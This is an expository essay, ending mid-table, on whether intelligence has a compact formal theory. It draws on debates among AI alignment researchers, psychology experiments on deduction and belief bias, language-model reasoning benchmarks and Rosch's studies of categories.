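# Whether Intelligence Has a Compact Formal Theory

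## The question and the argument from informal reasoning

Intelligence, in the loose sense most researchers share, is the ability to learn, form accurate beliefs and reach goals across a wide range of situations. Researchers disagree about whether it has a compact theory, meaning a brief one that still yields many detailed, checkable consequences. Some expect something like a branch of physics, where a few principles cover many cases, while others expect only a long catalogue of what particular brains and programs do.

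In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, framed the disagreement by asking whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, p = mv, and the same equation covers a thrown ball and a planet. An organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of descendants it can expect to leave, and no biologist can write an equation for it in terms of simpler traits. Thick fur, for example, raises fitness on the tundra and lowers it in a desert, and the size of the effect depends on the animal's diet, metabolism and predators. Ngo argued that the full function would depend on the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment.

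Ngo leaned towards fitness. He called the opposite outlook "realism about rationality" and listed beliefs that come naturally to people who hold it. One is that there is a single ideal theory of decision-making. Another is that a body of evidence determines one correct degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, dates the phrase to September 2018 and says that the participants disagree even about what the disagreement is.

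Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) posed an earlier form of the question in *How intelligible is intelligence*. They asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they must be a conglomerate of solutions to special cases. The word "efficient" matters because a short recipe that would work given unlimited time is much easier to write down than one that works on a real machine soon enough for the answer to be useful.

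### Older forms of the dispute

The hope for a short theory of thinking goes back at least to George Boole's *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854). Boole let a letter such as x stand for the act of picking out a class, such as the sheep in a field. Picking out the sheep twice gives the same result as picking them out once, so xx = x. Rearranging gives x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing is both a sheep and not a sheep. Boole took such equations for laws of the mind's own operations. Later in the century the logician Gottlob Frege separated logic from psychology, and *A Logic That Betrays* recounts his argument that the laws of logic would hold even if nobody's reasoning ever conformed to them. That left logic as a standard for thinking and reopened the question of how people actually think. Researchers in artificial intelligence inherited the problem, and by the 1970s they had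 split into "neats" and "scruffies". John McCarthy, a neat, wanted programs to derive what to do from axioms written in logic. Scruffies such as Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank built programs from many ad hoc devices and doubted that a few principles would ever replace them.

A version of this dispute reappeared among researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on the problem, described a disagreement between her colleagues there and Paul Christiano. It was over whether to try to align "messy" AI, of the kind that an automated search finds, or to develop "principled" AI from theories that resemble Bayesian probability. Taylor said MIRI's side had the intuition that something can look messy and still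 have simple principles that nobody has discovered yet. Her example was minimax, choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, which someone could in principle have worked out by studying how people think when they play games. She said Christiano's side had the intuition that good reasoning may be as hard to formalise as biology, which has evolution as a large-scale regularity but very little else that fits simple rules. She added that attempts to write down idealised human reasoning had often failed to produce the most capable systems, while systems that learned their own rules had done well. Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling.

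### Terms

People on both sides use words like "formal" and "messy" loosely, and a good deal of the argument turns on them.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Compact theory | A theory that a person can state briefly and that still yields many detailed, checkable consequences | The law of the lever: a see-saw balances when weight times distance from the pivot comes out equal on both sides |
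| Formal deduction | Deriving a conclusion by explicit rules that depend only on the form of the statements, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion | Every Sunday ticket costs half price; this is a Sunday ticket; so it costs half price |
| Plausible inference | Reaching a conclusion that the evidence makes likely but does not guarantee | The pavement is wet at dawn, so it rained (a street-cleaning lorry would also have wetted it) |
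| Pattern recognition | Responding to a new case by its resemblance to cases met before, without deriving the response from stated rules | Knowing a friend by her walk from across the street |
| Vague concept | A concept with borderline cases and no agreed sharp boundary | "Chair", applied to a tree stump with a cushion on it |
| Description length | The length of the shortest program that produces a given object | Short for a tiled floor, where one tile and an instruction to repeat it are enough; long for a gravel path, stone by stone |

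A compact theory must have consequences that people can work out. For this reason, Ngo did not count AIXI, a mathematical definition of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, just as he would not count physics as such a theory of biology. Physics may well determine in principle everything a bird does, but nobody can work out a bird's behavior from the equations.

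The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string of symbols x is defined exactly as the length of the shortest program that makes some fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. Switching to a different computer changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A program of a few dozen characters can print a million repetitions of "01". The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

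Something can look complex and still have a short description. The digits of pi look random, but a short program prints them. Failing to find a short description after a long search also does not prove that none exists, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string. An argument that intelligence has no short theory because human thought looks untidy has to answer both points.

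### The argument in three premises

Ngo wrote his essay to explain an outlook and said that he was not trying to justify it. He did not set out premises. The ones below are a reconstruction, and they are sharper than anything he committed himself to:

1. Most human reasoning links vague concepts and recognises patterns.
2. Reasoning of that kind has no compact theory.
3. What holds of human reasoning in this respect holds of intelligence in general.

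Therefore intelligence has no compact theory.

Ngo's own reasons match these fairly well. He wrote that "intelligence as implemented in humans and animals is very messy", that "so are our concepts and inferences", and that the same goes for neural networks, "the closest replica we have so far". In the discussion under the essay, he added that most human reasoning does not resemble mathematics. People "draw links between different vague concepts and recognise useful patterns", which he called "something we're nowhere near able to formalise". He later argued in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) that formal languages such as computer code can express only ideas that can be defined precisely, while natural languages can refer to concepts without clear, fixed boundaries. This mismatch would help explain the difficulty of formalising human reasoning.

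However, the claim that no compact theory exists is much stronger than the claim that researchers are nowhere near a formalisation. Ngo recognised this and called the lack of a formalisation "some evidence" against the possibility of one, which he thought people underrate if they take mathematical proofs as the typical case of reasoning. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out a further ambiguity. Attempts to understand intelligence hit dead ends for years, and then developers succeeded by "growing" AI systems without such understanding. Someone might conclude that there are no general principles to find, or only that the principles are too weird or complicated for humans ever to comprehend. The reconstructed argument aims at the first conclusion, but the track record is consistent with either, and also with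 a theory that researchers have not found yet.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, raised a separate objection to the step from humans to intelligence in general. She compared the human mind to the coastline of Africa. Nobody expects a simple equation for that coastline, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all planets. But people do expect a fairly simple theory of how planets work, which would cover which continental shapes are possible and which are more likely. Similarly, she argued, the human mind is one point in a very large space of possible minds, and a theory of the whole space could be simple even though most of the minds in it are not.

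Ngo had considered one fact that favours her side. Human intelligence can handle mathematics and rocketry, which played no part in its evolution, and this suggests that something general underlies the messy details. He answered by comparing intelligence to fitness again. An animal can thrive in an environment that is new to its species, but nobody concludes from this that fitness is easy to formalise. His answer seems fair, but it only removes a reason to expect a compact theory. It does not add a reason against one, and it does not affect the coastline objection.

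### Four things a theory could describe

"A theory of intelligence" could mean a theory of any of four things:

- An **ideal reasoner**, which has no limit on time or memory.
- The best that a **limited reasoner** can do, when it has to pay for its computation in time, memory or energy.
- A **learning procedure**, that is, the rule, architecture and objective by which a system changes with experience.
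- The **learned content** that the system ends up with, such as the synapses of a brain or the weights of a network.

A short theory of one of these need not give a short theory of another. In chess, for example, the ideal player takes only a few lines to define. A finished game scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of any other position, for the player about to move, is the best value that player can secure against the opponent's best play. Working backwards from the finished games fixes the value of every position, and so fixes perfect play. No computer can do this calculation from the opening position, because there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the observable universe. A player with three minutes to think has to ignore almost all of them. The definition of perfect play does not specify which to ignore, and nobody has an equally short account of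 how best to use the three minutes.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero (2017) learned chess by starting with the rules, playing against itself and adjusting a neural network after its games. This learning procedure can be described in a few pages, but nobody has a similarly short description of how the resulting network's millions of numerical weights evaluate a position.

Description length and compact theory come apart in this case too. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so anyone who reran the procedure with the same random numbers, on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, would get the same weights. A short program therefore produces them, and their description length is small. The program still gives no usable account of why the network prefers a bishop to a knight in some particular position. (A person's learned content would need a longer program, since it would have to include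 the person's experience.)

The observation that people link vague concepts and recognise patterns describes what they have learned, or how they use it. Kosoy made this point against Ngo, writing that mathematicians can completely understand a learning algorithm even if its internal state contains no description of the algorithm or the mathematics behind it. Similarly, people could find only hunches and resemblances through introspection even if the process that produced them had a tidy theory. Ngo agreed, but maintained the weaker claim that the informality of the main part of human reasoning is some evidence against such a theory. The strength of that evidence depends on how often short procedures produce untidy content, as one did in chess.

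### Natural selection as a counterexample

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, accepted the comparison with fitness but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought fitness was, if anything, less well defined than Ngo had suggested. Two animals of the same species start life at different distances from food, so they face different environments and selection pressures, and strictly speaking there is no single fitness function. Biologists still have a theory of natural selection. It says that heritable traits that lead to more offspring become more common, and it implies a lot about organisms that otherwise have little in common. Demski claimed that there is a similar theory of rational agency to be discovered. He compared MIRI's position to saying that biologists should want to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics' position to saying that biologists can do without it.

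Daniel Filan, another participant, pointed out how formal the theory of selection gets, and gave the Price equation as his example. In the simple case where offspring inherit a trait exactly, the equation reads:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Suppose four birds have beaks of 10, 10, 12 and 12 mm and leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 offspring. The average beak is 11 mm, the average number of offspring is 2, and the covariance is 1, so the average beak should grow by 0.5 mm. Averaging over the eight young birds also gives 11.5 mm. The equation holds for beaks, fur or running speed. However, it takes w as given, and w contains all the complexity that impressed Ngo, so explaining why longer beaks led to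 more offspring in that particular place requires a separate investigation.

This seems enough to show that we can't conclude that no compact theory covers fitness just because fitness is hopelessly complicated. Demski asserted that intelligence has a counterpart to natural selection but could not yet demonstrate it.

Ngo replied to Kosoy that such a theory might exist but be of little use. An abstract theory of evolution supports statements such as "species that reproduce sexually adapt faster to new environments", but it doesn't help anyone build a better bird. He expected an abstract theory of intelligence to support similar statements, such as "agents with more computing power do better in new environments". Kosoy answered that a mathematical theory of evolution might help someone build a better evolution, and that a person who wants better birds needs a theory of birds, which will be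 messier. Both expected the theory of a particular organism to be messy, but they disagreed about how useful the more general theory is.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, tested the question of worth by asking whether any theory of rationality will be precise enough to build many layers on. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because each layer in between behaves almost exactly as its description predicts. An imprecise theory supports conclusions about things directly next to it, such as the advice not to overuse antibiotics because bacteria will evolve resistance, but Shah doubted that it supports much beyond them. He guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough, and he took Demski to be guessing the opposite. *Something like realism about rationality* points out that Shah's doubt differs from Ngo's original one, because someone can grant that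 a mathematical theory of rationality exists and still deny that it would help to make AI systems safe. The argument from informal reasoning is about whether such a theory exists, so Shah's test bears on it only through the requirement that a compact theory yield detailed consequences. The test is a demanding version of that requirement, and much respectable biology would fail it.

### Ngo's restatement

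By 2020 Ngo thought that his essay had conflated two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works will be. The second is how well defined intelligence is in the limit, where people speak of "perfect rationality". He kept the name "realism about rationality" for a confident answer to the second. The two questions can have different answers. Investigators of electricity found lawlike relations between voltage, current and resistance before anyone knew about electrons, and without needing a notion of perfect electricity. Ngo suggested that fitness is a useful concept that breaks down at the extreme, because it is hard to make sense of a perfectly fit organism, which would live arbitrarily long and have arbitrarily many children. Perfect intelligence might break down in the same way. Of the four objects, he now had the strongest doubts about the ideal reasoner,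 and he thought that the way to reach a good theory was to study how actual intelligence works.

Demski partly agreed about the limit. He objected to the picture of his field as the study of perfect reasoners, citing work on limited ones such as logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can improve its beliefs about mathematics while it is still computing. He conceded that such work starts from idealised rationality and tries to make it more realistic. Ngo worried that this approach would not get far if the ideal is incoherent. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since probability theory grew out of idealised gambling problems and is now a standard tool for statisticians.

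Ngo later kept his claim about how people reason but held the conclusion less firmly, which makes it harder to read him as an opponent of compact theories. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said one could hope for a more precise theory of intelligence. He compared the current understanding of intelligence to that of energy at the start of the industrial revolution, when people were harnessing energy on a huge scale without a precise concept of what it was. He also called pattern recognition "more fundamental than a lot of people give it credit for", and was willing to treat explicit reasoning as a kind of pattern recognition in which the patterns have the right type of justification.

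## Everyday inference compared with deduction

According to the first premise, people mostly link vague concepts and recognise patterns, and only sometimes deduce. Psychologists have tested part of this claim since the 1960s by setting problems that have a deductively correct answer and varying the subject matter. Someone who relied on formal deduction alone would do equally well whether a problem was about letters, swans or beer.

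### Wason's four cards

The English psychologist Peter Wason published the best-known of these problems, the selection task, in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Participants choose which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

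- **D:** The number behind it might not be a 3, and that would break the rule. Turn it over.
- **F:** The rule only covers cards with a D, so no number behind the F could break it. Leave it.
- **3:** A D behind it would fit the rule. Any other letter would fit too, because the rule allows other letters to have 3s. Leave it.
- **7:** A D behind it would break the rule. Turn it over.

Most people choose the D, and many more add the 3 than the 7. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate below 10% for choosing the correct pair. People with mathematical education do better, but *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored under 50%.

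In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the age limit. Suppose the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. The officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which correspond to the D and the 7. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of the participants got this version right.

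Realistic content does not always help. British participants did well on versions about travel and postage, but Griggs and Cox could not reproduce those results with Americans, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. The postage version relied on a British rule that sealed letters cost more to send than unsealed ones. One explanation is that content helps when it reminds people of violations they already know about. If so, pattern recognition accounts for much of the 75% success rate, and people's successes support the first premise as well as their failures do.

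People can also choose the correct cards without any deduction. If the rule is changed to "if a card has a D on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other", the correct cards to turn are the D and the 3, and people do tend to choose them. But they chose the same two cards under the original rule. They pick the items that the rule mentions and pay little attention to the "not", which psychologists call matching bias.

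### Believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises, such as "All doctors can read; some people who can read own boats; so some doctors own boats". This argument is invalid, because both premises could be true even if no doctor owned a boat, but its conclusion is probably true. Replacing "own boats" with "are six years old" keeps the same form and makes the flaw much easier to see.

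Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured this effect, called belief bias, in three experiments. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a blog post about the study, gives these rates at which people accepted the arguments:

| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 8% |

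When the conclusion was believable, people accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. When it was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments almost six times as often as invalid ones, but still rejected more than half of the valid ones. They seem to have examined an argument mainly when they disliked its conclusion.

However, Evans and colleagues reported that logic had as substantial an effect as belief across their experiments. In the table, believability changes acceptance by an average of 65 percentage points and validity by only 19, so the table may understate how much logic contributed in the study as a whole.

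*Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reported an experiment in which 157 participants were slower and less accurate when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. The slowing suggests that many people register an argument's logical structure to some extent, even when they answer according to their beliefs, because someone who considered only believability would have no conflict to resolve.

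### A premise that removes a conclusion

In Ruth Byrne's suppression task (1989), participants learned that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she does have an essay to write. Almost everyone concluded that she will study late, an inference logicians call modus ponens: from "if p then q" and p, conclude q. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* reports that acceptance fell to 38% when Byrne added the premise that the student will study late if the library stays open.

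In classical logic, if some premises guarantee a conclusion, the same premises plus another one guarantee it too. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

Byrne's participants may not have made a mistake, though. The extra premise reminds them that libraries close, and they may reasonably take the original statement to have meant "if she has an essay to write and the library is open". On that reading the argument no longer has the form of modus ponens, and the conclusion doesn't follow unless they also know that the library is open. The experiment therefore shows that people use what they know about the world to decide what the premises are, not that they cannot apply the rule. Adding a premise of the same form about a different reason to study, such as an exam, does not suppress the inference, so the effect depends on the content of the added premise.

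The British psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think that new information can overturn almost all everyday inferences. *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (Oaksford and Chater, 2009) gives the example of a drinks machine. If you put in 50p you get a can, and you have put in 50p, so you expect a can. But the machine may be empty, the coin may jam or the power may fail. If such failures make the first premise false, as a logician could insist, then nearly every "if" sentence that people rely on is false as well. Oaksford and Chater conclude that monotonic inference, in which new information never overturns a valid conclusion, "scarcely applies anywhere outside mathematics".

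### Three explanations

Psychologists disagree about what people are doing when they fail these tasks. According to theories of mental logic and mental models, people try to deduce but run into limits. Oaksford and Chater argue that people are solving a probabilistic problem instead.

Martin Braine and Lance Rips proposed theories of mental logic, in which the mind contains rules of inference much like those in a logic textbook, including modus ponens. Rips's theory has no rule for modus tollens, which goes from "if p then q" and not-q to not-p. People have to reach not-p indirectly, by supposing p, deriving q, noticing the contradiction and giving up p. This takes more steps than modus ponens, which would explain why people accept modus tollens less often.

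In the selection task, a person would treat the visible side of a card as a premise and infer what should be on the back. The D leads to a 3 by modus ponens, so the theory predicts that people will turn the D. Some people may also read the rule in reverse, just as "if you wash the car, I'll give you £5" suggests no money for an unwashed car. They would then infer a D from the 3 and turn that card too. Drawing a conclusion from the 7 requires the longer derivation, so few people should choose it.

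**Mental models.** In Philip Johnson-Laird's theory, people reason by imagining situations rather than by applying rules to sentences. *Reasoning about possibilities* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind runs small-scale models of the world to anticipate events. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that looks nothing like the sea but predicts the tides correctly. Craik thought that reasoning itself used verbal rules, but Johnson-Laird extended the idea of models to reasoning.

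Wason's rule is true of three kinds of card: a D with a 3, another letter with a 3, and another letter with another number. It is false only of a D with another number. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* explains that people represent the possibilities that make a statement true and leave out the one that makes it false, which saves working memory. They may begin with only the D and the 3, and fill in the rest only if they make the effort. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the D, often with the 3, and that only those who consider the missing cases will think of the 7.

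Oaksford and Chater object that both theories treat choosing a card and judging an inference as the same reasoning, which does not fit the data. Choosing the 3 corresponds to affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring p from "if p then q" and q. Choosing the 7 corresponds to modus tollens. People accept modus tollens more often than the fallacy when they judge the inferences directly, but they choose the 3 more often than the 7.

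In Oaksford and Chater's probabilistic account, "if p then q" means roughly that q is probable given p. Someone testing such a rule cannot settle it with a few cards, and will do best to pick the ones likely to reduce uncertainty the most.

Suppose the rule is that swans are white, and each card has a kind of bird on one side and a colour on the other. Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses. On the first, 90% of swans are white. On the second, swans are no more likely to be white than other birds, so 30% of them are. Either way, 20% of the cards are swans and 30% are white. The person starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely. Uncertainty is measured in bits by the formula

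H = −h log₂ h − (1 − h) log₂(1 − h)

where h is the probability of the first hypothesis. At h = 0.5 the uncertainty is 1 bit, as for a coin toss.

Now turn over the swan card. If it is white, Bayes' theorem gives

h = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

and the uncertainty falls to 0.81 bits, a gain of 0.19. If it is some other colour, h falls to 0.125 and the gain is 0.46. The person can't know in advance which will happen, but white has a probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The expected gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.30 bits. The same calculation for the other cards gives:

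| Card shows | Counterpart in Wason's task | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Swan | D | 0.30 |
| White | 3 | 0.12 |
| Another colour | 7 | 0.06 |
| Another bird | F | 0.02 |

Because both properties are rare, the two most informative cards are the counterparts of the D and the 3, the pair that people often choose. Someone who suspects that a certain mushroom causes a rash should ask people with rashes what they ate. Asking people with healthy skin could turn up someone who ate the mushroom, which would count against the theory, but most of them will never have eaten it.

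The account also predicts when people should switch from the 3 to the 7. Suppose instead that 70% of cards have the first property and 80% have the second, and that the rule would raise the second figure to 95% among cards with the first property. The counterpart of the 7 is now worth about 0.21 bits and the counterpart of the 3 only 0.02. Oaksford and colleagues tested this in 1997 with a version that let people choose many cards of each kind, and participants chose more counterparts of the 7 when the second property was common. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues failed to find such effects in 1999 and 2004. Oaksford and Chater attribute these failures to weak manipulations of the probabilities. That explanation would be too convenient without evidence, but they also report that an effect appeared with Oberauer's materials once participants had sampled the cards and seen how common each kind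 was.

They explain the drinking-age result separately. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking law but does not refute it, because a law is not a hypothesis. A police officer wants to catch violators, and only the beer card and the 16 card could reveal one. On this account, the jump from under 10% to 75% occurs because people are pursuing a different goal in each version, not because familiar content makes them more logical. Leda Cosmides, an evolutionary psychologist, has argued instead that people evolved a special ability to detect cheats. Her explanation also predicts the right cards, but it is more specific to social rules and explains less about Wason's original version.

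### Informal reasoning with a formal theory

The probabilistic account is a compact formal theory of plausible inference. It fits in a few lines and has testable consequences, including some that surprised people who considered the usual choice a blunder. Oaksford and Chater agree with Ngo that everyday reasoning is seldom like mathematical proof, but they still describe it mathematically. So we cannot conclude that reasoning has no formal theory just because it is not deductive, and the second premise needs a separate argument.

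Oaksford and Chater's account of everyday inference leaves out a lot. In their method, which they call rational analysis, they work out the best response to a problem and check whether people approximate it. They do not specify how the mind finds that response. They suggest that people judge how probable q is given p by imagining that p is true, adjusting everything else accordingly, and seeing how likely q then seems. Nobody has a general method for making that adjustment. Turning a cup upside down normally doesn't affect the street outside, but it can if the cup is in an alarmed display case and the noise draws a crowd. Deciding which beliefs an event should affect is a version of the frame problem, which Oaksford and Chater wrote had not been solved in forty years of artificial intelligence research.

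In the swan example, the hard part was coming up with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The theory gives a short account of how to use those numbers, but no comparable account of how a person arrives at them, and a defender of the second premise can say that the real complexity lies there. This reply has some force, especially since critics complain that Bayesian models can fit almost any behaviour, and people sometimes break the laws of probability, for instance by rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. But the defender would then be claiming only that some of this reasoning has a compact theory and its inputs do not, which is weaker than the premise.

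Non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion, are a formal alternative to probability. Some researchers have used them to model the suppression task. Oaksford and Chater think this work soon ran into difficulties, but it is still another attempt to give explicit rules for inferences that classical logic does not cover.

### What people can deduce

The same experiments provide a fair amount of evidence that people can deduce. Almost everyone accepts modus ponens when no one has raised a doubt about the premises. The participants who rejected Byrne's longer argument had, in effect, found a counterexample in which a student has an essay to write but the library is locked. Logicians also show that an argument is invalid by describing a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Few participants accepted invalid syllogisms with absurd conclusions,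 which suggests that people can find counterexamples quite well when they are suspicious.

Time and schooling also seem to help, within limits. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests of the selection task, participants who took longer were more accurate. The slowest 15%, who spent over 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance on realistic rules but stayed near chance on arbitrary ones. A bonus for good performance made no significant difference. Mathematicians score better, perhaps because of their training, though people who find such problems easy may also be more likely to study mathematics.

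Some simple deduction may not need schooling. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues reported an experiment in which infants aged 12 and 19 months saw two objects whose tops looked the same. One went into a cup with only its top showing, and then the other came into view, so an infant could work out by elimination what was in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. Looking times are indirect evidence, and an infant might keep track of the objects without anything like the rule "A or B; not A; so B". But the result makes it harder to treat deduction as purely a product of education.

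People can reason validly from premises they only partly believe. Adults often use elimination, for example, to reason that the keys are in the kitchen or the car, they are not in the kitchen, so they are in the car. The inference is valid even though the belief that the keys must be in one of the two places is a guess. Similarly, Evans points out in *Deductive Reasoning* that conditional advice such as "catch the 8.00 train and you'll be on time" is useful even though the train might break down.

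### The same tests on language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, with no rules of logic written into it. Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to an early generation of large models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On very easy inferences, both groups did well and content had little effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. On the selection task, the models were generally more accurate than the people, and both groups did better with realistic rules. Among the easy inferences and the syllogisms, the models were also more confident on the problems that people answered faster.

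They suggested that the models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or that believability may be a good guide for anyone learning from the world, since most of what people say and encounter is believable. Neither explanation requires a special mechanism for beliefs or social rules. One general learning process was enough to produce effects that psychologists had often explained separately for each task.

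Results from later tests are more mixed. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and plausibility agree, minus accuracy when they conflict. The best models had almost none, with 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Llama 3.2 3B had 46.9 points.

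The high figure probably overstates belief bias, however. The researchers grouped nonsense conclusions about "blargs" and "zimons" with the unbelievable ones, so most of the problems on which logic and plausibility "agree" were invalid arguments. By their counts, a program that rejected every argument would get 64 of those 82 problems right but only 20 of the 78 on which logic and plausibility conflict, for an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only about 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its score may reflect a tendency to reject arguments. This problem does not affect the main finding about the best models, which were almost always right on both sets.

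*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also found a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model. The model was more useful when it translated each syllogism into a formula and a theorem prover did the deduction. Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove the effect. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the written steps often justify the answer that already fit prior beliefs.

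Even models trained specifically to reason still do better on the selection task when the rule is realistic than when it is arbitrary. Abe and colleagues compared rules about what people must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves when there is blood, with rules that paired things arbitrarily. All nine models did better on the rules about conduct. With no worked examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved all the conduct problems and 70% of the arbitrary ones, while Qwen 3 14B solved 97.5% and 52.5%. These are open-weight models, and stronger systems may have a smaller gap.

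Models can also come to follow formal logic more closely than people do. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested inferences on which textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree. Classical logic counts "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false. The argument "Paris is not in Spain, so if Paris is in Spain, my cat speaks Latin" is therefore valid. Hardly anyone would accept it in conversation, but the reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time. Models without the extra training in reasoning often came closer to everyday judgement if they wrote out their steps. When the researchers told the models to use common sense, the two gpt-oss models still gave the formal answer about as often as the everyday one.

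Even the correct formal answer can be unclear. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tested models on 24 forms of syllogism, nine of which are valid in traditional logic but not in modern logic, because only traditional logic takes "all unicorns have horns" to imply that there are unicorns. GPT-5's answers agreed perfectly with one of the two standards, in English and in Chinese, while the older GPT-4o followed neither consistently.

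These results weaken any claim that a system that learns from human language must reason as people do. Early models showed the human pattern without anyone designing it, but on syllogisms it has nearly disappeared in some later models. The third premise, which generalizes from human reasoning to all intelligence, therefore needs more support than the resemblance Ngo saw between neural networks and brains.

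### How much everyday thought is deductive

The first premise is that *most* human reasoning is informal. Laboratory tasks cannot measure that proportion, because the experimenter decides how many problems to set and how hard to make them. A success rate of 10% or 75% therefore does not indicate how often people deduce in everyday life. Oaksford and Chater base their conclusion that everyday reasoning is almost never deductive on examples and an argument about monotonicity, not on a count of everyday inferences.

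A direct count would have to sample daily life. Researchers could message people at random times, ask what they had just concluded and why, and then ask whether any further fact could overturn the conclusion while the stated reasons remained true. Three difficulties would come up almost immediately:

- People leave premises out. "It's Sunday, so the shop is shut" is a plausible inference as it stands and a deduction if the speaker also had in mind that the shop shuts every Sunday. With enough unstated premises, any inference becomes valid.
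- Many inferences happen too quickly for anyone to report, and people may invent tidy reasons afterwards.
- The answer depends on the unit. The search for the keys counts as a guess if we look at the whole and as a deduction if we look at the final step.

The last difficulty makes "almost never deductive" a less dramatic claim than it sounds. Nearly all everyday conclusions may be uncertain even if people often use deductive steps to reach them.

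The experiments show that people treat arguments of the same form differently depending on their content, even when instructed to answer strictly logically. Rules that depend only on form cannot explain this by themselves, so this is good evidence for the negative half of the first premise. The experiments give much less support to the positive half, that people link vague concepts and recognise patterns instead. A person who chooses the D and the 3 might be matching words, imagining a single situation or estimating which card is more informative, and only the first is clearly pattern recognition.

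## Vague concepts and the attempts to formalise them

Studies of how people sort ordinary things into categories provide better evidence that they link vague concepts. A strict definition of "bird" lists conditions that all birds and only birds meet. Psychologists long assumed that people's own concepts work the same way, and their experiments used categories like "all red triangles". In the 1970s, several began to test everyday categories instead.

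### How people sort things

Eleanor Rosch of the University of California, Berkeley, found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, although nobody doubts that a penguin is a bird. Psychologists call this typicality. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an online introduction, reports that people classify typical members faster, learn them earlier and tend to mention them first, as in "apples and lemons", among other effects.

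Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes an item typical of its category. They took 20 items from each of six categories and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and each item's score was the sum of its attributes' weights, so an item scored highly if it shared a lot with the rest of its category. The rank order of these scores correlated with the rank order of typicality at 0.84 to 0.94.

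Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 items. Four of the categories had one such attribute and two had none, and some of the universal attributes were no use as definitions, such as "you eat it" for fruit. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested that the things a word covers may be like the members of a family, who share noses and chins in various combinations without all sharing any one feature. The typical members, however, had plenty in common:

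| Category | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |
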